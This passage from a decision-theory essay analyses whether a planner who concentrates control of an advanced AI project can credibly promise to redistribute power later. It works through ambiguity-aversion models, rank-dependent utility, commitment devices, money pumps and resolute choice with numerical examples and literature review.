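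A controller who keeps power for this reason can truthfully say they cannot rule out that handing it over is certain to fail. But the planner could foresee that this situation would arise if Y turned out to be false, and still made the promise.

Now suppose that never concentrating control has a known 50% chance of going well, so that it is worth 50.

| Planner | What the planner does | Value at the start |
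|---|---|---|
| Naive | Concentrates control, then keeps it if Y is false | 33.3 |
| Sophisticated | Never concentrates control | 50 |
| Resolute | Concentrates control, then redistributes it | 66.7 |

The naive planner ends up carrying out a plan they ranked below never concentrating control. The sophisticated planner gives up a plan worth 66.7 because they expect to break it, so a reliable commitment device would be worth up to 16.7 points to them.

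### When the reversal happens

The preference can reverse even when the planner has some evidence about B. If the evidence narrows b to a range, the preference reverses whenever the top of the range is above 1/3 and the product of its top and bottom is below 1/9. A planner who puts b between 20% and 50% will reverse, while one who puts it between 25% and 50% will redistribute as promised. Every range centred on 1/3 meets both conditions, however narrow.

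The direction of the reversal depends on which odds the planner knows. If the planner knew that B, rather than R, had a probability of 1/3, they would at first intend to keep power and later prefer to give it away. If they knew only the probability of Y, the two options would tie on both dates. A promise to redistribute is therefore most at risk from planners who at first know more about how well plural government would work than about how well the project's own rule would.

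What the controller learns also matters. If the controller learns whether R is true, the planner can write both responses into the plan, telling the controller to keep power if no one but the project's leaders would govern well and to redistribute it otherwise. The controller will agree with whichever instruction applies when the time comes.

A controller may also be able to delay the decision and look for more evidence. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, give the example of a biotech company's chief executive who wants to know whether a new drug works. Proof may turn up at any time, but only if the drug works. At the start, the executive's worst case is a long and costly search for proof that doesn't exist, so the executive plans to give up after a certain time. When that time comes, the worst case is abandoning a drug that works, so the executive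 keeps searching.

Suppose a controller has promised to hand over power by a deadline unless evidence of some danger turns up. If the deadline arrived with nothing found, the controller could extend the search in the same way. By postponing the handover repeatedly, the controller would keep power without ever announcing a decision to do so.

In the model that Auster and colleagues use, this happens only if the better action depends on the state and neither state is worse under both actions. If one state is worse under both, it is always the worst case, and the person behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with a pessimistic prior. By the same reasoning, a planner who is unsure only about how dangerous the world is, and expects danger to be equally bad under any government, has no reason to reverse.

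### Adding priors until the plan is consistent

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, worked out when a maxmin planner who considers only what can still happen will be dynamically consistent. The planner must update prior by prior, and the set of priors must be *rectangular*. To test this, take the probability that Y is false from one prior, m, and the probabilities of R and B given that Y is false from another prior, p. Combine them into a new probability function:

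P(R) = m(not Y) · p(R | not Y), P(B) = m(not Y) · p(B | not Y), P(Y) = m(Y).

The set is rectangular, for someone who will learn whether Y is true, if every such combination already belongs to it.

The planner's set fails the test. The prior with b = 2/3 gives Y a probability of 0, and the prior with b = 0 gives R a probability of 1 if Y is false. Combining the first prior's probability for Y with the second's conditional probability for R gives a function in which R is certain, although every original prior gives R a probability of 1/3. To make the set rectangular, the planner has to add this function and all the other combinations, and the probability of R can then be anything from 1/9 to 1.

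With the larger set, redistributing is worth 0 and keeping is worth 33.3 at the start, as on the due date. The preference no longer reverses, but only because the planner never wanted to redistribute. The planner knew that plural government had a 2/3 chance of going well, but now values it as though that chance might be zero.

A less extreme set gives a similar result. In Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn, the equivalent of b lies between 1/6 and 1/2. With that range, making the set rectangular lowers the starting value of redistributing from 66.7 to 44.4 and leaves the value of keeping at 50. Epstein and Schneider conclude that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic".

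In partial defence, they distinguish the probability laws that a person thinks possible from the set of priors that the person uses to choose. The planner can still believe that R has a probability of 1/3 while using the larger set, because that set also reflects reasoning backward from later choices. Rectangular sets are also natural where evidence comes one step at a time, as when someone has only a rough idea each day whether a price will rise or fall the next.

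A real staged plan may well be like this. The planner may have a vague estimate of how likely Y is and another of which government would work if Y is false, but no reliable overall figure for R. Rectangularity would then have little downside for the planner. The objection is serious only if the planner has good evidence about the overall figure, as Ellsberg's gamblers do.

In this example, the planner with a rectangular set and the sophisticated planner both refuse to concentrate control. The sophisticated planner would welcome a commitment device, but the planner with a rectangular set, who would rather keep power than redistribute it, has no use for one. If such a planner has promised to redistribute, the promise was insincere or had some other purpose, such as winning other people's consent.

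Other parties could therefore ask the planner at the start how low the chance of redistribution going well could be. If the answer is 0, they shouldn't rely on the promise. If the answer is 2/3, and the controller later keeps power because the chance might be 0, the controller has reversed and can't claim to have held that view all along.

Hill (2020) argues in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that many apparent reversals come from drawing the wrong decision tree. In Hill's example, an investor is considering a company that is testing a drug. The company might report only whether the drug performed badly, publish the full results, or publish nothing. Consistency concerns the possibilities the investor is actually planning for. Hill proves that a consistent investor who plans for exactly two reports, such as "Y" and "not Y", must already have rectangular beliefs. Hill infers that anyone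 with Ellsberg's preferences must be planning for something else.

This seems too generous to someone who knows exactly what they will learn and has Ellsberg's preferences anyway. But a controller could draw an excuse from Hill's argument. If the project promises only to redistribute power "when it is safe", the controller can claim that the promise never covered the news that arrived. That claim is much harder to believe if the plan lists the possible findings in advance and what will follow from each.

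### Dropping priors that conflict with the plan

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) keeps the planner's original ranking but changes how the controller updates. When Y turns out to be false, the controller can discard every prior under which redistributing is worse than keeping, and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. Redistributing is at least as good as keeping if B is at least as likely as R, so the controller retains the priors with b of at least 1/3. After the update, B has a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. Redistributing is worth 50 and keeping is worth 33.3, so the controller honours the promise.

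The drawback appears if Y is instead a state in which neither government would do well. At the start, keeping power is worth 33.3 and redistributing it is worth 0, so the planner intends to keep it. If Y turns out to be false, the same method discards the priors with b above 1/3. Keeping power is then worth 50 and redistributing it is still worth 0.

These two controllers started with the same priors, have both learned that Y is false, and face the same options with the same payoffs. Yet one thinks B is at least as likely as R, and the other thinks R is at least as likely as B. They disagree only because of what would have happened if Y had been true.

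The controller's beliefs also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose a compromise between keeping and redistributing is worth 55 in states R and B and 100 in state Y. At the start, its worst-case value is 55, so the planner still prefers to redistribute. But once Y is ruled out, redistributing beats the compromise only if B is more than 55% likely, so the controller has to discard some priors that were acceptable before. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any consistent way of updating maxmin preferences must depend on the available options.

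Older methods of discarding priors do not solve the problem. In maximum-likelihood updating, for instance, the controller retains only the priors that gave the highest probability to what happened. When Y is false, that leaves b = 2/3, so redistributing is worth 66.7 and the controller keeps the promise. But in the version where neither government would do well in Y, a planner who meant to keep power would now want to give it away. Hanany and Klibanoff report that every earlier method produces a reversal in at least one of the two versions.

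A controller who updates in Hanany and Klibanoff's way might explain the handover by saying that plural government is at least as likely to work as the project's own rule. The evidence is as compatible with b = 0 as before, but the controller has set that prior aside because it conflicts with the plan, so listeners would be wrong to take the explanation as a report of the evidence. It would be more candid to say, "I planned for this situation, and I am doing what I planned." That is close to resolute choice, and Hanany and Klibanoff describe their approach as in the spirit of McClennen's work.

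### Other theories of ambiguity

Maxmin is an unusually pessimistic rule, but less pessimistic rules can also lead to reversals. Epstein and Le Breton (1993) proved a much more general result in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian*. Suppose someone satisfies all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle, both before and after learning something, and is dynamically consistent whatever they learn. Their choices must then rest on a single probability function, which they update by Bayes' rule. That excludes Ellsberg's usual choices but not Buchak's rule, which also uses a single probability function.

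The theorem applies even to planners who let their earlier plans influence their later preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff avoid its conclusion by requiring only that the chosen plan still be best later, whereas Epstein and Le Breton require the planner's whole ranking of the options to stay the same. Epstein and Schneider avoid the conclusion by requiring consistency only for the news that the planner expects.

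Three well-known alternatives to maxmin also produce the reversal in the staged plan:

- *Choquet expected utility* gives events weights that need not add up to 1. If B and Y each have a weight of 0 but "B or Y" has a weight of 2/3, the starting values are the same as under maxmin, and the counterpart of prior-by-prior updating gives the same later values too. Lapied and Toquebeuf find that the principles of dynamic choice restrict the two models in the same way.
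- *Alpha-maxmin* takes a weighted average of an option's lowest and highest expected utilities, with a weight of α on the lowest. If the controller updates prior by prior, keeping is always worth 33.3 points more than redistributing once Y is false. At the start, redistributing is better if α is above 1/2. Anyone who gives the worst case more weight than the best will therefore reverse.
- The *smooth ambiguity* model assigns probabilities to the priors themselves and penalises options whose expected utility varies a lot between them. Suppose the planner considers only b = 0 and b = 2/3, thinks them equally likely, and averages the square roots of the expected utilities before squaring the result. At the start, redistributing is worth 66.7 and keeping 62.2. Once Y is false, Bayes' rule makes b = 2/3 three times as likely as b = 0, and redistributing is worth 37.5 and keeping 46.7.

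The repairs also apply to the smooth ambiguity model, with similar drawbacks. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2023), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that smooth preferences can be consistent and forward-looking only under a condition that resembles rectangularity, and only in a narrow set of cases. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends plan-dependent updating to the smooth model and several others.

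In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) identify a further drawback of models of consumption over time in which people value a plan by working backward from its later stages. Combined with a standard assumption about preferring better outcomes, these models imply constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Roughly, this means that people's aversion to ambiguity can't change when every outcome improves by the same amount of utility.

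Epstein and Le Breton's theorem relies on Savage's axiom that which of two events you would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize, and someone might reject that axiom. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, therefore derive a reversal without it. They assume that people can rank all their options, that these rankings are transitive, and that people ignore states they have ruled out.

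Suppose someone would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on extraterrestrial life existing, and would also rather bet against heads than against extraterrestrial life. They then learn whether the two propositions match, meaning both are true or both are false. If they match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on life, and a bet against heads pays the same as a bet against life, so the person is indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

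If the propositions don't match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet against life, and a bet on life pays the same as a bet against heads. Someone who still prefers betting on heads to betting on life must then prefer betting against life to betting against heads, which reverses one of their original preferences. If they no longer prefer betting on heads, they have lost the other original preference. So at least one of the two preferences will disappear or reverse whichever answer they get. Elga and Gustafsson argue that this makes the person exploitable.

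The argument also covers planners with rectangular priors, if they are averse to ambiguity in this sense. Such planners are safe from reversals only when the news is of the kind they expected, and a project that controls advanced AI for five years is likely to learn much that is of other kinds.

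## The planner who foresees the reversal

A sophisticated planner works backwards from the due date. In the example with known odds, a controller whose project is still in doubt values keeping power at 45 and redistributing it at 36, so the planner predicts that the controller will keep it. That rules out the plan to concentrate control temporarily, which is worth 64. The remaining options are concentrating control permanently, worth 58.75, and never concentrating it, worth 60.84, so the planner decides not to start.

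A naive planner with the same beliefs and caution starts the project to get 64 but ends up carrying out the plan worth 58.75. Foresight makes the sophisticated planner 2.09 points better off than the naive one, but still leaves them 3.16 points short of the plan they liked best.

### What a commitment device is worth

Reducing the utility of every outcome by some amount lowers REU by the same amount. The planner would therefore accept any device that guaranteed redistribution and reduced utility by less than 3.16 in every outcome. One such device is a penalty of more than 9 for keeping power. The controller would then choose to redistribute on the due date, so the penalty would never be imposed.

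The value of a commitment device depends on what would happen without the project. Suppose the world had only a 0.75 chance of the best future if nobody concentrated control, so that never concentrating it would be worth 56.25. The sophisticated planner would then start the project, fully expecting to keep power if the outcome was still in doubt on the due date, and any promise to redistribute would be a lie. Foresight stops this planner from starting only if the chance is above about 0.77. Below that, the planner is not surprised by the reversal, but foresight does not protect anyone who relied on the promise. In the 0.75 case, a commitment device would still be worth up to 5.25 to the planner.

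Other parties might offer such a device and treat a refusal as a warning. If the device is expensive, they learn little from a refusal, because an expected-utility maximiser who will redistribute anyway has no reason to pay for it. They learn more if the device is free and allows for foreseeable exceptions, such as the collapse of the intended recipients, because a planner who sincerely expects to redistribute then loses nothing by accepting it.

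A device that might fail is worth much less than its success rate suggests. Suppose it forces redistribution with probability c, and otherwise the controller keeps power. The staged plan is then worth 58.75 − 1.5c + 6.75c². A device that works half the time raises this value only to 59.69, and the planner still won't start unless the device works at least 68% of the time. A device that works less than 22% of the time makes the plan worse than having no device, because it adds a small risk of getting nothing instead of a guaranteed 45 and only slightly raises the chance of getting 100.

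### Paying for a dominated plan

So far the sophisticated planner has missed out on a plan they preferred, but never concentrating control might still have turned out better. A small change to the example rules this out. Suppose the planner can no longer choose never to concentrate control, but can hand the project to a trustee who will run it in exactly the same way and will certainly redistribute control. The trustee's fee makes every outcome worse by 2, so futures worth 100 and 0 become worth 98 and −2. This option has an REU of −2 + 0.8² × 100 = 62.

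The sophisticated planner expects to keep power if they run the project themselves, so they hire the trustee, which scores 62 against 58.75. But this plan is dominated, because running the project and then redistributing would have been 2 points better in every state of the world.

In 1988, Hammond based his general argument for expected utility on decision trees. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates it in terms of regret, using Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would raise the price to $2,228.41, and the man thinks the difference is trifling. But if he already had the car, he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio. He can see before he buys that adding the radio would be a mistake, which is different from being disappointed by bad luck.

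Hammond assumes that, for each event a person might learn of, a ranking determines which of two consequences they would regret choosing. He asks whether avoiding predictable regret, as defined by these rankings, can explain the person's behaviour in every finite decision tree and in what remains of a tree after some moves. He proves that it can if and only if each ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies the independence axiom, and the rankings together satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle.

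The REU planner fails this test. Keeping power is the regrettable choice under their ranking at the start, but redistributing it is the regrettable choice under their ranking once the outcome is in doubt, so no policy avoids both. But Hammond's framework assumes that what is regrettable on the due date depends only on what can still happen. A planner who thinks the earlier plan also matters will reject that assumption, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it. The philosopher Katie Steele criticises Hammond's original argument in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) and replaces it with one closer to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

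In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) adapts one of Hammond's trees into a case with the same structure as the trustee's offer. He argues that the fee isn't essential. The planner prefers the prospect of redistributing at the start but prefers to keep power on the due date, so whichever plan they follow, they act against a preference at some point. Gustafsson needs only two premises to call this irrational: nobody should follow a plan when they prefer the prospect of another available one, and rational preferences can never force a person to break a requirement of rationality.

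Allais's and Ellsberg's choices need a further argument, because someone can make them without preferring either option once the shared branch is gone. Gustafsson's argument uses a case that begins with a coin toss, and the figures from the staged plan fit it. The planner gets a project whose other branch is the easy success, worth 100, if the coin lands heads, or a catastrophe, worth 0, if it lands tails. As soon as the coin lands, they must choose between keeping and redistributing. They prefer redistributing after heads, by 64 to 58.75, and keeping after tails, by 11.25 to 9.

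Now suppose the option they prefer costs 1 in every outcome and the other is free. They still pay, whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, that policy gives them equal chances of the redistribution gamble, 100, 45 and 0, all less 1. Refusing to pay both times would have given them the same chances without the charge. To protect themselves, they would have to fix both choices before the toss. Deciding before they learn how a project turns out isn't enough, because they already do that. They make only one choice after the toss, so they have no later choice to predict.

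Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”* (1988) uses sequential cases to compare two departures from expected utility, giving up independence and giving up ordering, the requirement that a person be able to rank any two options. Seidenfeld argued that people who give up independence but still rank everything can fall into what he called sequential incoherence, where their series of choices leads to a lottery they considered, at the outset, worse than something they could have guaranteed. The philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, which lets some options go unranked, was supposed to avoid this. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld likewise find that people need independence to avoid a form of Dutch book in sequential problems.

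According to Steele, Seidenfeld's argument depends mainly on future choices between branches that a person will be indifferent between when the time comes. In the staged plan, a controller whose outcome is in doubt would be indifferent between redistributing and a sure 36. At the start, though, a plan that leads to redistributing is worth 64, and one that leads to the sure 36 is worth 52. The controller's choice therefore makes a difference of 12 points to the planner, who cannot predict it even by knowing the controller's preferences.

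### Was the better plan available?

Briggs used a case of this kind against REU. As Buchak recounts it, Rhoda, an REU maximiser, prefers Allais's sure million to the riskier gamble. Before choosing, she can accept some information along with a small reward. Whatever she learns, she will be at least as willing to take the riskier gamble as the sure million, and the reward is too small to make up for that. So she declines and takes the sure million without the reward. Yet she could have accepted the information, collected the reward and still taken the sure million.

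Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when an available plan dominates it, and that a naive Rhoda would be irrational. But Buchak denies that the better plan is available to a sophisticated Rhoda, because at the start she can choose whether to hear the information but not what she will do afterwards. Briggs replies that the whole plan is available because Rhoda can perform each action in it when its time comes, even if she can't choose the whole plan at once.

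For Buchak, the answer depends on what an agent is. On the *time-slice* view, a person is a series of momentary selves. The present self can influence a later one by setting up penalties or removing options, much as it could influence another person, but it cannot make the later self's decisions. Sophisticated choice makes sense on this view, and so does the claim that only present options are available. On the *holistic* view, a single agent acts over the whole period. The better plan is then available, but the agent no longer has a good reason to treat its own later choice as a fact to be predicted. Buchak concludes that Briggs's objection combines sophisticated choice, which suits the time-slice view, with a notion of availability that suits the holistic view.

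Treating the planner and the controller as two players makes the comparison concrete.

| | Value to the planner at the start | Value to the controller, outcome in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project, then redistribute | 64 | 36 |
| Run the project, then keep | 58.75 | 45 |
| Hire the trustee | 62 | 34 |

The planner and the later controller would both rather run the project and redistribute than hire the trustee. They still end up with the trustee because the planner knows that a controller who has the chance will keep power. Game theorists usually blame neither player for such an outcome, since each does the best they can given what the other will do. Buchak likewise says that it is unfortunate that Rhoda loses the reward, but that none of her successive selves has acted irrationally. A minority of game theorists think the players should jointly adopt the better pair of actions. Buchak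 notes that they would presumably say the same about selves, in which case Rhoda should choose resolutely and won't lose anything.

This defence works well if the controller is someone else, such as a successor who takes over the project in year four. The planner can't choose for that person, so paying the trustee is sensible. The defence is more awkward if one person fills both roles. A planner who says, "I can't decide now what I will do in five years, any more than I could decide it for a stranger," justifies the fee but also admits that their promise is worth little.

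According to Buchak, decision theorists who accept sophisticated choice and also think it irrational to end up with a dominated series of acts must reject REU. They can keep REU by giving up either commitment. Buchak suggests that resolute choice may be the better option for anyone who thinks a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack.

### Paying not to know

A sophisticated planner can also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose that just before the due date, a review will report whether the project has achieved the easy success. If the planner settles whether to redistribute before the review, they will choose to redistribute, and the arrangement is worth 64. If they decide afterwards, they will keep power whenever the outcome is in doubt, and the arrangement is worth 58.75. The planner would therefore give up as much as 5.25 in value to cancel the review.

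An expected-utility maximiser would never give anything up to avoid free information that affects only their own decision. This review would be harmless but worthless to them, because they would redistribute control regardless of its findings.

Only incomplete information makes the REU planner worse off here. If the review also revealed whether redistribution would succeed, the controller would redistribute only in that case and otherwise keep power. The plan would then have a 0.8 chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yield 45, making it worth 45 + 0.8² × 55 = 80.2, which is 16.2 more than deciding in ignorance. So a project that cancels reviews may have nothing to hide, but this reasoning doesn't justify objecting to thorough reviews.

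A planner who doesn't know the odds is in a similar position. In the version based on Ellsberg's urn, redistributing is worth 66.7 if the planner decides before learning whether state Y is false. If they decide afterwards, they will keep power when Y is false, and the arrangement is worth 33.3. They would give up as much as half of the 66.7 to avoid learning this before they decide.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider such behaviour absurd. They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person making it wouldn't regret it after seeing it analysed, without learning any new facts. People who judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone fail this test, because they recognise the error once somebody explains it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect ambiguity-averse people to be similarly embarrassed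 to discover that they would pay to remain ignorant. They say that a statistician who preferred not to look at all the data "should feel rather embarrassed".

Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the defence that a planner who restricts their own later choices is like a smoker who throws away cigarettes. The smoker has a physical craving that no argument will remove, and a player in a game who makes an irrevocable commitment does so to influence an opponent. An ambiguity-averse planner has neither reason. They are protecting a plan from their own way of reasoning about uncertainty, which they could change instead.

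Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the planner isn't averse to information. A planner who decides before the review has less information than one who decides afterwards, but can carry out the plan they prefer. Siniscalchi compares this with a choice between an even chance of 10 or 0 and a sure 2. Someone who takes the gamble needn't enjoy risk, because the gamble has a higher average payoff. A person with a square-root utility function, for example, is risk-averse but would still take it. To find out whether someone dislikes information itself, we would have to offer them the same power to commit with and without the information.

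Information could never make the planner worse off if they could commit to any plan, because they could commit to one that ignores it. Siniscalchi changes the urn example to make the information useful. In terms of the staged plan, suppose that in state Y only the project's leaders would govern well. A planner who won't learn whether Y is true can do no better than keep power, which is worth 33.3. A planner who will learn this and can commit would keep power if Y is true and redistribute it otherwise, which is worth 66.7. A planner who will learn it but can't commit would keep power in both cases, which is worth 33.3. The lack of commitment therefore cancels the entire benefit of the information. In an example with four states, it cancels only part of the benefit.

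Siniscalchi also questions the comparison with cravings. Both sides agree that people should have a chance to reconsider. If the planner has studied the reversal and still prefers to keep power when Y is false, a theorist can dislike that preference but can't call it a mistake that reflection would correct. Siniscalchi also doesn't see how to separate legitimate urges, which people may plan around, from illegitimate ones, which they must get rid of. He concedes that naive choice isn't rational, because it can lead to strictly dominated outcomes.

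The title *Two out of three ain't bad* refers to the fact that a theory can't combine full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that every way of living with this limit is embarrassing. They argue that a planner who restores consistency by updating as Hanany and Klibanoff recommend will let sunk costs affect later choices. In their example, someone can pay for a bet that wins a prize if a yellow ball is drawn. If the ball isn't yellow, they must then bet on black or red. They pay and later bet on red if the price is low, but don't pay and later bet on black if it is high. Siniscalchi replies that a theory without consequentialism is meant to let the past matter in this way. Blaming the sunk cost also seems misleading, since the later bet changes because of the yellow prize that the money bought.

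Siniscalchi's argument about information is the stronger one. The planner who cancels the review would gladly read it if the handover were already certain, so it is hard to say that they dislike knowledge. This reply doesn't resolve Al-Najjar and Weinstein's deeper complaint that the planner shouldn't need protection from their own judgment. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of ambiguity aversion also makes it look less foolish in a staged plan. They suggest that people learn to avoid unknown odds because, in ordinary life, someone else may be manipulating the odds, and then misapply the lesson to an urn that nobody can manipulate. Rivals and prospective recipients may well try to influence how the redistribution of AI turns out, and if they do, the planner's wariness is at least partly sensible strategy.

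### An argument with fewer assumptions

Under Siniscalchi's defence, a sophisticated planner will still pay for commitment. Elga and Gustafsson argue that nearly everyone who is averse to ambiguity can be made to pay in this way, whatever theory describes their choices. The payment makes them victims of a *money pump*, in which someone gives up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free.

Their definition of ambiguity aversion makes no mention of probabilities. Take an outcome a that someone prefers to an outcome b. Let bet(H) be the bet that yields a if the proposition H is true and b if it is false, and let bet(not-H) be the reverse. The person is averse to ambiguity, with H the clearer proposition and U the murkier one, if

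bet(H) ≻ bet(U) and bet(not-H) ≻ bet(not-U),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". In one of Elga and Gustafsson's examples, a patient can choose a well-studied medical procedure with a 50% chance of a complete cure, or either of two new ones. Nobody knows the new procedures' chances, but exactly one of them would work, and failure means immediate death. A patient who prefers the well-studied procedure to each of the new ones is averse to ambiguity.

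The main premise is *Learning Elimination*. Once someone learns that E is true, their preferences between acts depend only on what those acts yield in states where E is true. Suppose you hold two lottery tickets and learn that the winning number is either 5 or 18. You now need to compare only what the tickets pay on those two numbers. Elga and Gustafsson stress that Learning Elimination doesn't entail the sure-thing principle, which instead restricts preferences before any news arrives. Buchak's theory and maxmin expected utility violate the sure-thing principle but are compatible with Learning Elimination.

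Let S be the proposition that H and U have the same truth value. The last section used a coin and extraterrestrial life to show that an ambiguity-averse person who learns whether S is true must lose at least one of the two original preferences. The result depends on Learning Elimination, which makes two bets interchangeable once they pay the same in every remaining state.

| | If S is true | If S is false |
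|---|---|---|
| bet(H) pays the same as | bet(U) | bet(not-U) |
| bet(not-H) pays the same as | bet(not-U) | bet(U) |

If S is false, someone who still prefers bet(H) to bet(U) must therefore prefer bet(not-U) to bet(not-H), which reverses the second preference. Anyone else who can rank all their options has lost the first preference, for bet(H) over bet(U).

The person also can't avoid the problem by treating one of the answers as too unlikely to matter. If they ignored the possibility that S is false, they would have been indifferent between bet(H) and bet(U) from the start. If they ignored the possibility that S is true, they would have treated bet(H) as equal to bet(not-U), and bet(U) as equal to bet(not-H). Their two preferences would then imply that they prefer bet(H) to itself.

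Elga and Gustafsson count it as a reversal when someone prefers X to Y now but will find Y at least as good as X whatever they learn. The REU planner's preference for redistributing fits this definition, even though the planner knows all the odds. After the easy success, the planner will find redistributing and keeping equally good, and if the outcome is in doubt, the planner will find keeping better. The second half of the argument therefore applies to both kinds of planner.

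For that half, Elga and Gustafsson assume that a person always prefers an option to the same option with a small penalty, and that if they prefer X to Y, they also prefer X with some small enough penalty to Y. Suppose the REU planner already has a plan to redistribute that carries a penalty of 1 in every outcome. They can accept a further penalty of 1 to make redistribution binding now, or they can decline, wait for the news and then choose.

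```
[1]--- pay 1 more ----------------> redistribute, less 2: 62
 |
 +--- decline
        |
        o--- easy success ---[2]--> redistribute, less 1: 99
        |                     +---> keep: 100
        |
        o--- in doubt -------[3]--> redistribute, less 1: 35
                              +---> keep: 45
```

At nodes 2 and 3, the planner would switch to keeping power, so declining the offer would lead to the plan to keep power, worth 58.75. The planner therefore pays the extra 1 to secure 62. If they had declined and then refused to switch, they would have had the original plan, worth 63. The initial charge of 1 ensures that the planner would switch even after the easy success, when the two options would otherwise tie.

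Reasoning of this kind usually requires backward induction, which critics distrust because it can require predicting that a person will behave rationally at points they could reach only by behaving irrationally. Getting there would be evidence that the prediction was unreliable. Elga and Gustafsson assume only that the person chooses rationally at points they can reach without choosing irrationally. Suppose it were rational to decline at node 1. The planner could then reach nodes 2 and 3 without making a mistake, so they would choose rationally there and switch to keeping power. Foreseeing this, they should have paid at node 1, which contradicts the supposition. Paying ends the problem at once, so the argument never depends on what someone would do after a mistake.

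Exploiting naive planners takes a different money pump. Suppose a naive planner has a project that will keep power and whose outcomes are each 1 better than usual, at 101 or 46. The planner values this project at 59.75, and so exchanges it for the plan to redistribute, which is worth 63 to them after a charge of 1. When the news arrives, they exchange that plan for the ordinary plan to keep power, which yields 100 or 45. In every state, they end up with 1 less than the original project would have given them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give a similar example with Ellsberg's urn.

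### Where a defender can resist

The proof assumes that people can rank any two options, both before and after the news. This assumption fails in Levi's theory and several others, in which ambiguity leaves a person unable to say that either option is better or that they are equally good. Elga and Gustafsson don't answer such theories here, but they cite separate work in which Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences also lead to money pumps. The proof wouldn't apply to a controller who couldn't rank keeping power against redistributing it, but that might not reassure other parties.

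Someone could also reject Learning Elimination. Hanany and Klibanoff's controller does this by using the original plan and the payoffs in states already ruled out to choose which priors to keep. This blocks the reversal, but the controller can no longer say that only the remaining possibilities matter. The option doesn't help much for an REU planner who accepts the principle, as Buchak's theory allows, and whose reversal doesn't depend on the proof about H and U.

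The assumption about small penalties excludes people who use ambiguity only to break ties. Someone who prefers known odds when all else is equal, but wouldn't pay even the smallest amount for them, can't be money-pumped. Elga and Gustafsson don't count such people as averse to ambiguity, because their behaviour can match that of an expected-utility maximiser. Ellsberg's gamblers would presumably pay at least a little for known odds.

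Even if the pump works, it may not show that the planner is irrational. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that anyone drawing that conclusion would also have to show that suitable rival preferences are safe from pumps, and answer the many objections to treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality. Buchak's defence of Rhoda is one such objection. If a person can't make their later choice now, the plan worth 63 was never available to the planner, and the extra 1 was a fair price for something like it.

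The planner can also refuse to act on the preference they predict they will have. Elga and Gustafsson's argument covers sophisticated and naive choosers, but not resolute ones. A planner who can decline the offer at node 1 and still redistribute at node 3, despite preferring to keep power, gets the plan worth 63 without paying anyone to enforce it.

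## The controller who carries out the plan anyway

A resolute planner starts the project because concentrating control and then redistributing it scores 64, more than any other plan. On the due date, with the outcome still uncertain, the planner scores keeping power at 45 and redistributing it at 36. They redistribute it anyway, although no penalty or trustee forces them to. By their own ranking that day, they give up 9 points, and if redistribution fails, everyone gets 0 instead of a safe 45.

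A resolute planner therefore gets a better plan than a foresighted or naive one would. But that ranking was made at the start of the project, and a controller in year five may well ask why it should still matter.

### A bargain between earlier and later selves

McClennen's answer is that a resolute chooser achieves "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves" (quoted in Jaffray, 2013, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*). The trustee's offer from the last section is a good example, because both selves would save the fee if the planner could rely on the controller to redistribute.

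The original example is less favourable. There the sophisticated planner never concentrates control, so the controller must compare redistributing with a world in which the project never existed. That world has a 0.78 chance of going well. If this chance is the same whether or not the project would have succeeded easily, that world is worth 60.84 to the controller, who will wish the planner had never begun. The controller gains from the bargain only if a world without the project would have had less than a 0.6 chance of going well in the doubtful cases. For the overall chance to be 0.78, the chance in the cases where the project succeeds easily would then have to be more than 0.96.

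The same gap appears in a problem that McClennen describes and Lotito works through. Someone prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. They are offered a draw with a 34% chance of winning, after which the winner chooses between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. They can instead take a ticket that pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise. A sophisticated chooser knows that they would take the sure $2,400 if they won the draw, so they pick the ticket, which pays $1 more whether they win or lose. A resolute chooser enters the draw and, if they win, gambles on the $2,500.

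That is the plan they liked best at the start. But if the same draw decides what the ticket pays, the later self would rather have had the ticket, whether they win (when it pays $2,401) or lose (when it pays $1). Only the earliest self prefers the resolute plan, so it is hard to call it a bargain that benefits both the earlier and later selves.

Even where both selves gain, the controller could gain more by cheating. Once the planner has turned the trustee away, the controller can keep power and have 45. Jaffray says the selves might still cooperate because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. A planner who could tell that they would later keep power would have hired the trustee, so only people who will redistribute get the chance to do so. This is a good reason to want to be resolute at the start, but a weaker reason to redistribute in year five, when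 the controller can't change the planner's decision to turn the trustee away.

### Counting risks that have passed

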